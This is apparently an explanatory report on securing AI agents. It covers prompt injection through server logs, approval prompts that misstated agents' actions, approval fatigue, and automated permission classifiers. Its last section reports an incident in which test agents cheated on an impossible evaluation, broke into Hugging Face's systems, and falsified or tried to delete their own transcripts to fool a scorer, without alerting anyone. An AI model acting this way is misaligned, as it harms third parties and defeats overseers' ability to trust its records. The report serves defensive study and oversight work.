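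### Cleaning telemetry by its structure

A filter has to recognise malicious text, which is hard when the text resembles an ordinary diagnosis. AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, instead identifies the fields that outsiders can write to and hides all their contents from the agent.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for that marker. Outsiders can write to any field where it appears. A language model drafts a template for each kind of entry that separates those fields from the rest, and the software checks that the template works. This produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel system.

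When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each untrusted field with a neutral label. A failed login would change like this:

| Field | Who supplies it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The server | The real time |
| Type of error | The application | The real error |
| Username | The visitor | "User 12" |
| Page the visitor came from | The visitor's browser | "Page 16" |

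The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 50 times. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks with AIOpsShield, and none succeeded. They also tested whether cleaning the data made an agent worse at its normal work, giving it 12 repair and diagnosis tasks with no attack, three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but 36 runs each way are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

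The tasks may also have favoured the defence, because they involved faults such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, which an engineer can diagnose without knowing what any visitor typed. If a booking system crashed whenever a guest's surname contained an apostrophe, the agent would see crashes for User 12, User 31 and User 40 in the cleaned log, but not the apostrophes in their names. A person with the original log could find the pattern quickly.

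AIOpsShield protects only the fields its search finds, and some log entries have too little structure for a template. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the templates, because a model wrote them. The defence also does not protect against false text from other sources, such as a malicious tool installed for the agent.

AIOpsShield can restore the original text in the finished diagnosis so that engineers can read it. If a second agent uses the diagnosis to carry out the repair, this would also expose that agent to the planted text. In the first version of their paper, Pasquini and colleagues warn operators to turn restoration off in that case.

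### Limiting the assistant and tracing its claims

Shah recommends giving a log-reading agent only the tools it needs. If it can read logs but cannot change anything, planted text cannot make it damage the system. This is safer than giving an agent powerful tools and telling it not to use them, as Llama's 30% result shows. Read-only restrictions also have to cover displaying outside content and contacting other servers, as well as running commands. TechRepublic's *GrafanaGhost* argues that a process does not need those first two abilities, which mattered in Grafana's case, just because it needs to read a lot of data.

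Taking away these powers protects the system from the assistant, but the assistant can still deceive people who read its output. Gemini Cloud Assist did not have to change any settings to show an engineer a phishing link. To guard against this, readers need to know where each statement came from.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software around a model label every piece of text with its source and level of trust, and keep the label when the model summarises the text. The software must attach the label itself, because an outsider could write a false one into the log.

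Trust labels are hard to preserve in summaries. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one line from an outsider marks the whole summary as untrusted. Most server logs contain such lines, so engineers would see the warning constantly and learn to ignore it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or recording a source for each claim. They also propose storing a link to the full record and a hash of that record.

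With a source for each claim, a summary might read:

- Logins failed 140 times after 09:00. Source: the server's error count.
- The database version is out of date. Source: text that a visitor typed as a username.

The second claim no longer looks like a finding. However, a link doesn't prove that a claim is true, and a model could attach the wrong link. The link also has to be visible. Gemini Cloud Assist already gave users access to the original entry, but they had to open it themselves.

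Labels matter more if an assistant remembers past incidents. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. An assistant could store a sentence written by a stranger and, months later, treat it as if it were the company's own knowledge.

### Whether a human check is enough

Many companies require an engineer to approve repairs, which can make false telemetry less dangerous. Pasquini and colleagues measured what agents proposed, not how often engineers would have accepted it, so their 90% figure overstates the danger wherever a person decides. If Grafana Labs' account is right, its assistant's warnings would also have given users several chances to stop.

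The engineer uses a summary because she has no time to read the log. If she checks a proposed repair only against the summary, she is relying on the assistant to check its own conclusion. The planted repairs were also meant to look routine. The most successful, at 93%, was returning to an older software version, which is a common and often correct response to a fault.

The agents also made false diagnoses more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which was not in the planted text, and added it to the explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the explanation. Pasquini and colleagues expect this to mislead automated reviewers too.

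An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a careful engineer. If she rejects 80% of harmful proposals and agents propose the attacker's repair in 90% of attempts, each attempt would have an 18% chance of succeeding, and ten independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, because an engineer who caught one false diagnosis would be more suspicious of the next.

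Checking an AI assistant's diagnosis is much more useful if the engineer uses records that outsiders cannot write to. If the assistant blames errors on a recent database upgrade, for example, she can look in the company's deployment records to see whether anyone upgraded the database before the errors began.

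## Approval prompts that did not show the real action, and designs to repair them

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that in several of six AI coding assistants, the approval prompt did not name the file that the assistant would actually change. An engineer can check an assistant's reasoning carefully and still approve a change she didn't intend, because she can only judge what the prompt shows.

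The flaw put developers at risk when they opened a project that an attacker had prepared. The assistant could change a sensitive file outside the project, which in the worst case gave the attacker lasting access to the developer's machine. Wiz demonstrated this in its own tests and reported no attacks on real users.

| Tool | What the developer saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the wrong file name | Fix released on 22 May |
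| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fix released on 27 May |
| Cursor | A prompt with the wrong file name | Fix released on 5 June |
| Augment | No prompt | Receipt confirmed, no fix |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Receipt confirmed, no fix |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the wrong file name | Report rejected |

Google, Amazon and Cursor each took about three months to release a fix. Most Amazon Q users received Amazon's fix automatically. Windsurf's maker, Cognition, took nearly four months to confirm it had received the report.

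SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was assessing its parent company alongside that company's competitors. But the main facts don't depend on Wiz's judgement, since Amazon confirmed its fix in a public statement, Cursor gave the flaw a CVE entry, and Wiz quotes Anthropic's objection directly.

### Who is responsible for a mistaken approval

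Anthropic told Wiz in February that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that Claude Code tries to withstand. Developers have to confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it. In Wiz's scenario, the developer had confirmed this and then approved the edit.

On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic added that Claude Code already had a warning for this situation. It said the warning came out of an internal review and shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the issue. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user, but it lists version 2.1.42 as affected, although that version came after 2.1.32. One guess is that the first version of the warning missed Wiz's case.

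There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's original position. A hostile project can harm a developer in many ways, for instance through a program she runs while testing the project, and no prompt can make such a project safe. Asking her once whether she trusts the folder gives her one clear point at which to decide.

Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information, and that a user's approval is "formally present but substantively empty" when the prompt shows the wrong file name. It doesn't claim to have settled the question, but it notes that most of the vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

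Wiz seems to be right about the prompt itself. The software shows it even after a developer trusts the folder because she may still want to refuse a particular edit, and she can't do that if the prompt names a different file. The software could also easily find the real file, while she would have had to stop and investigate every file name. In some of Wiz's tests, the agent had even identified the real file in its written reasoning, but the prompt left it out.

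Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, that oversight requires more than putting a person nominally "in the loop". The person also needs the power to intervene, access to information about what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. Users of Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity could stop the edit but lacked accurate information about it. Users of Amazon Q and Windsurf could not stop it, because the buttons appeared only after the edit. In either case, it is hard to hold the user responsible for the decision.

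Wiz recommends that assistants work out a file's real location before showing the prompt, warn clearly if the file is outside the project, and never change a file before the user agrees.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised the same problem long before AI agents did. Someone who signs an electronic document reads it on a screen, but the signature covers the underlying file, and a dishonest program can make the two differ. Security engineers' principle of "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed file. Makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, apply this principle by giving the device its own screen, so an infected computer cannot change what the owner reads before she approves a transfer.

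European payment rules contain a related requirement for online payments. The customer's approval code must be tied to one amount and one payee, the customer must see both, and changing either cancels the code.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set out a test for approvals of AI agents' actions in *Approve What, Exactly?*. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat window fails the first condition, since anyone who controls the chat can type it. An approval for a whole session fails the second because it is not limited to a specific action.

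Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives two reasons why agents are harder to handle than wallets. First, in many agents, the program that an attacker may have taken over also writes the description shown to the user. Second, a user may not understand a computer command even when it is displayed accurately, whereas an accurately displayed bank transfer is easy to understand.

### An email with a hidden recipient

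Suppose the purchasing manager's agent is about to email the revised order to the supplier, but text in an earlier message has led it to bcc a stranger. The agent describes the email to the manager accurately, except that it leaves out the bcc.

| | Prompt that the agent writes | Card built from the real action |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The supplier | The supplier and an unfamiliar outside address |
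| Warning | None | The email has two recipients |
| Agent's explanation | Makes up the whole prompt | Sits in a closed box marked as untrusted |

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that produces the second kind of prompt. It would handle the email like this:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. The agent has no other way to send email.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description, with the tool, every recipient, the subject, the full text and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
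3. The gateway computes a hash of this description.
4. The gateway checks the company's policy, which in this case requires approval for an email to a new recipient.
5. The gateway builds a card from the description and displays it on the manager's phone. This step is trusted rendering.
6. If the manager approves, her phone signs the hash together with a number that makes the approval valid only once.
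7. The gateway sends the email exactly as it stands in the stored description. This step is effect binding.

If D is the description and H is the hash function, the phone signs a value that includes

h = H(D)

The gateway will run an action D′ under that approval only if H(D′) = h. If one character of an address changed, the hash would differ and the gateway would not send the email.

Both steps are necessary. Without trusted rendering, the manager could read a description that omitted the hidden copy while her phone signed the email that included it. The signature would be valid and would cover the action that ran. If effect binding were missing instead, the agent could show her the email without the stranger's address, wait for her approval and then add the address.

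Copying the payment rule literally would not protect this email, because the rule only requires that the customer see the amount and the payee. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, a card that showed only those two items let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for a card that showed everything.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with an automated proof tool. The proofs assume that the manager decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only she can register her phone, and that the page displays the card accurately. When they removed any one of these assumptions, the tool found an attack. Software cannot guarantee the first assumption because it concerns human behaviour.

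Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits that developers use to build agents and could measure effect binding in eight. Four of the eight lacked it, so someone with access to a paused run could change the action after a person had approved it. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. These findings describe default behaviour, and a careful development team could close several of the gaps itself.

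### How many prompts a cautious design needs

An approval card for an email is easy to read because an email has obvious parts, such as recipients and a subject. Coding agents mostly run commands, and software has to work out what a command will do before explaining it.

Weng built a prototype that tries to do this. It examines each command and any script the command would run, then reports security-relevant facts, such as whether the command would run code from the internet. If it cannot determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and prompts the user. Commands it recognises as harmless run without a prompt.

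Weng tested the prototype on two public collections that other people had written. The first contained 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and silently let through the other 133, all of which used a program on its list of trusted tools. The second contained 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on the trusted list. It also asked about some commands it did understand, such as deletions, so it would have prompted the user for 95.9% of the examples.

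For a developer whose agent runs 200 commands a day, these rates mean:

- 174 commands that the prototype cannot explain
- about 192 approval prompts in total
- about 8 commands that run without a prompt

Over an eight-hour day, that is one prompt every two and a half minutes, and nine out of ten would show her little more than that the software can't determine what the command does.

The real number would probably be lower, because the second collection covers 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while a typical agent probably uses a few dozen common ones repeatedly. A company could put those on the trusted list, but attackers can abuse common tools too, so a longer list means more silent failures. Weng reduced silent failures from 15.0% to 10.0% by improving the analysis, so the trade-off isn't completely fixed.

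The prototype let through none of the attacks in a small set that Weng had written, but it did much worse on the independent collection. This is a good reason to distrust any security tool whose makers tested it only on their own examples. Weng also assumed, but did not build, the parts of the design that stop an agent from running commands by another route or interfering with the prompt.

### Tests with simulated people and language models

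Kodathala and colleagues tested their gateway against 609 simulated attacks in which the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when approval prompts showed the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the prompts showed the trusted card. The policy allowed the actions in that 3% without asking anyone.

The approver in that test was a program that compared the prompt with the user's task and never got tired or distracted. The researchers also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The card made no difference for that approver, and the attack still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation from the card cut the rate to 5%. If real people behave like the second approver, showing the agent's explanation on the card could remove most of the card's benefit.

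Some companies already use language models as approvers, so the researchers also tested 15 recent models from nine developers on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the card. The weakest model refused 90% when given the card. When an email had a hidden recipient, as in the example above, all 15 models approved the request based on the agent's description but refused it when given the card.

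When shown the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when shown the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The rates ranged from 0% to 39% depending on the model, so a company would need to test its chosen model on its own kind of requests.

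Showing the card on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over showing it on a trusted display on the agent's own machine. This result was almost inevitable, because none of the simulated attackers took over that machine's display. A phone should help against an attacker who does, because the phone is in a different trust domain.

Floods of requests remained a problem. When a compromised agent could ask as often as it liked, a simulated human approver always gave in eventually. The gateway allowed only one open request per session, limited the rate of new ones and locked the agent out after three refusals, but floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The researchers could test for flood limits in seven existing toolkits and found none.

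Neither Weng nor Kodathala and colleagues tested people. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, and results for language models don't show what a busy engineer would notice.

### When every detail in the prompt is true

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the underlying invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The file name and recipient are correct, so the user would see the problem only if they knew what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

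Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
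| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The second row is the closest evidence from human subjects on trusted rendering, and it shows a much smaller improvement than the one for language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because two thirds of the unsafe requests depended on earlier steps that even an accurate description of the final action would not reveal. But the result suggests that people will still approve many requests they should refuse if accurate prompts are the only safeguard.

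The consequence summary showed participants, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

A summary's accuracy also depends on the software that writes it. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it missed one, the user would see a reassuring, well-organised summary that omitted the violation, and might find it more persuasive than a plain log.

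### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most actions are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to read.

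Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, and some reports involved both. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything.

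Weng's prototype would produce 192 prompts a day. Hossain and colleagues' participants typically took 23 seconds to judge an action from its exact details, so reviewing 192 prompts at that rate would take about 75 minutes a day. Few developers would spend that long on commands that are nearly all harmless.

People approve unsafe actions for reasons other than fatigue. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that someone who delegates a task to an agent thinks like a manager and focuses more on whether the job is done than on whether it is safe. A request from their own assistant usually doesn't put people on guard the way a suspicious email from a stranger does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watched agents depended on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and how tired or rushed they were.

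Anthropic measured the effect of fatigue with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

These testers did far worse than Hossain and colleagues' participants, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt. The most likely explanation is that dangerous requests were rarer in Anthropic's test. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so participants had reason to check each one carefully. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real work. But they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose,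 so developers protecting their own files might do better than 13.6%.

One way to reduce fatigue is to let users set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

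| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest to them | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| They set their own rules first | About 40% | 10.9 |

The rules did not help because participants mostly avoided making them. Offered "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, they chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the system prompted them about. Yan doesn't establish why they were more lenient than the participants who approved everything one at a time. Having set the rules may have made them feel that the system was already under control.

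Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it. But 74% of the rule-setters approved access to private messages when the prompt appeared, which is harder to explain that way.

### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that judges risky actions before they run. Anthropic launched it as a trial on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for individual and team plans from 14 August. It has since become the default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

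The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not read the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted text. This is similar to trusted rendering, except that the reader is a machine. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

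In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not authorise erasing its history. The GhostApproval dispute raised a similar question about how much a general approval covers. Anthropic said it had found no fix for these errors that did more good than harm.

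An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits on what the agent could touch. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and that 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. Many of those out-of-scope actions were probably edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier because developers can review and reverse them later. The test dates from April 2026 and concentrated on the hardest kind of request, so 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. But the test shows that the classifier was weak when users left their wishes unclear, which they often do.

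Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied a set of successful attacks, auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also gave auto mode the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed.

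Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so auto mode can have added little protection.

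Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because customers can leave an agent running for longer if it doesn't stop to ask. Still, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the study were considerably biased. Auto mode is probably safer than a tired user who clicks through prompts, but Anthropic has not shown that auto mode is safer than a careful reviewer. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

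Referring only doubtful actions to a person does not guarantee a good decision either. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Reducing the number of prompts also shifts risk to the actions that no longer trigger one. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who grew more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the gateway prompted the user about everything and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. Under the second policy, most successful attacks involved actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

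A company could combine these approaches. The purchasing manager's agent could answer routine supplier emails without asking her. An automated approver would check those replies and block anything clearly harmful instead of passing it to her. She would see a prompt only for payments and new recipients, perhaps a few times a day. Each prompt would be a card built from the real email, without the agent's explanation. The company could also occasionally add an obviously wrong request to her prompts, as Anthropic did with its testers, to check whether she still reads them.

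## Agents that altered their own transcripts: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Agents in tests usually work without approval prompts, so the transcript is the main record of what an agent did. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and some falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

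Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used previously unknown flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and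 downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

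### Why agents falsified their transcripts

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades each run, would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

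This mistaken belief led to both the attack and the falsified transcripts. Most agents that joined the attack hoped to find information at Hugging Face about the scorer. Others worked to make their transcripts look innocent. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with them, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

Between 9 and 11 July, agents developed ways to make a transcript show a tool call or result that differed from the real one, and shared these methods on the message board. Several agents seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting, failing their tasks for the benefit of the others.

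Agents that had already seen a flag also tried to remove the evidence from earlier in their transcripts by editing or deleting log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. Agents often recognised this in their written reasoning and tried anyway. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an entry already in the real transcript.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim in falsifying transcripts was always to fool the scorer, never a person. Attempts to deceive people were rare. The clearest were the misleading descriptions agents attached to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face.

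None of the agents warned anyone. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. A reporting channel might have helped those that saw no way to report, but most agents never raised the possibility of alerting anyone.

### How the investigators found the false entries

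The investigators looked for contradictions within the transcripts. In one case, the recorded command could not have produced the recorded result, and the agent then wrote in its reasoning that the fake had worked. Agents also announced new techniques and reported on their trials in the message archive.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching. The investigators had it read every transcript in sections and list any entries that showed a particular behaviour, with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5. They ran 12 of these sweeps, each for a different behaviour.

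An early sweep for deception missed the falsified results. The investigators discovered them in follow-up work and then added a sweep specifically for tampering. That sweep and further analysis found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. The sweep still missed some falsifications, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit to OpenAI that agents had succeeded in falsifying results. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended after that visit, the published account would probably have said that agents wanted to alter their transcripts, but not that some had done so.

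Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, says that all the falsifications the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests. This is partly to be expected, because this kind of search is less likely to find subtle fakes. METR replies that the gap between crude tests and tampering that erases all evidence of itself is large, so it would have expected to find some cases in between.

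This is a reasonable argument. The agents developed their techniques on a message board that the investigators could read, so a major advance would probably have left some sign there. But METR acknowledges that it did not search the messages thoroughly for one.

### What the 7% measures

About 7.4% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed (96 of roughly 1,300) contained at least one falsified tool call. The share of tool calls that were falsified would be far smaller, because most transcripts were extremely long and the fakes in them were small tests.

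The transcripts were also not a random sample. OpenAI chose 1,196 of them by searching for signs of contact with the main message board, where agents shared the tools for falsifying results. It had chosen an earlier, overlapping set of about 285 for signs of involvement in the intrusion.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. METR examined only some of them, so nobody can calculate the falsification rate for the whole evaluation from its figures. If the total was 30,000 and none of the unexamined agents falsified anything, the rate would be 0.3%.

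The number is even less useful for other systems, because these agents were unusually persistent, could share tools, and believed a program would grade their transcripts, and many had impossible tasks. An ordinary office agent might have no reason to falsify anything, while an agent with more to hide and a better technique might do it more often.

OpenAI later ran its models on ExploitGym with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The test measured break-ins, not falsified records, but it suggests that rates measured in one set-up are a poor guide to rates in another. In an initial scan of its evaluations, METR found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. METR's own breaches that year came from outside attackers.

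### A disagreement about the logs

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the 96 transcripts came from OpenAI. Neither report explains the difference. The two organisations published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

OpenAI may have been describing different runs or separate logs. It may also have meant that no agent changed a log after the software had written it. If a log accurately stored a result that was already false when it arrived, both statements would be true, but a reviewer reading the log would still be misled.

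METR's finding deserves more weight on this point, since it gives a count and a worked example.

### The evidence and its gaps

The investigators' two main sources were an archive of the message board and the transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. The archive had 1.2 million entries, which made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

They checked the archive against the transcripts by picking 100 archived messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more they found the likely author but not the action, and for one they found neither.

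Completeness is 0.93 on Brömme's measure, with a plausible range of about 0.86 to 0.97 from sampling error alone. The test covers only actions that left a message on the board, so it can't measure how many other actions are missing.

The investigators had already run a similar test on their second visit, when they had only the 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They tried to find out who wrote 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity, and provided a larger set. Without the archive, the investigators would have had much less reason to suspect that most of the activity was missing.

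Even the larger set had gaps. Agents' virtual machines sometimes reset, which erased recent parts of their transcripts, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents also communicated in places the archive did not cover, though METR believes this was a small minority of the traffic.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such errors matter little for the general story, but they cast doubt on some claims about which agent did something first.

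A more serious problem is that OpenAI copied the message archive on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thinks they had little reason to. It thinks the agents probably did not change the archive in any important way, but could not rule that out.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the investigation's date range, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These covered what the agents did, how they collaborated, why they acted as they did and whether they concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

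OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free model credits from OpenAI for the analysis. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

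A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation carried out under "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The criticism of the terms is fair, though the findings were not especially flattering to OpenAI. The investigators reported the falsified transcripts, described the gaps in their data and received a much larger dataset when they asked for one. The limits on scope matter more than the redactions. An outsider can use the report to judge how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

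### Using AI to investigate AI

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI. If each of the 1,300 transcripts held two million tokens, which is probably low since many ran to several million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages were cryptic, and the reports were long and often buried the main findings.

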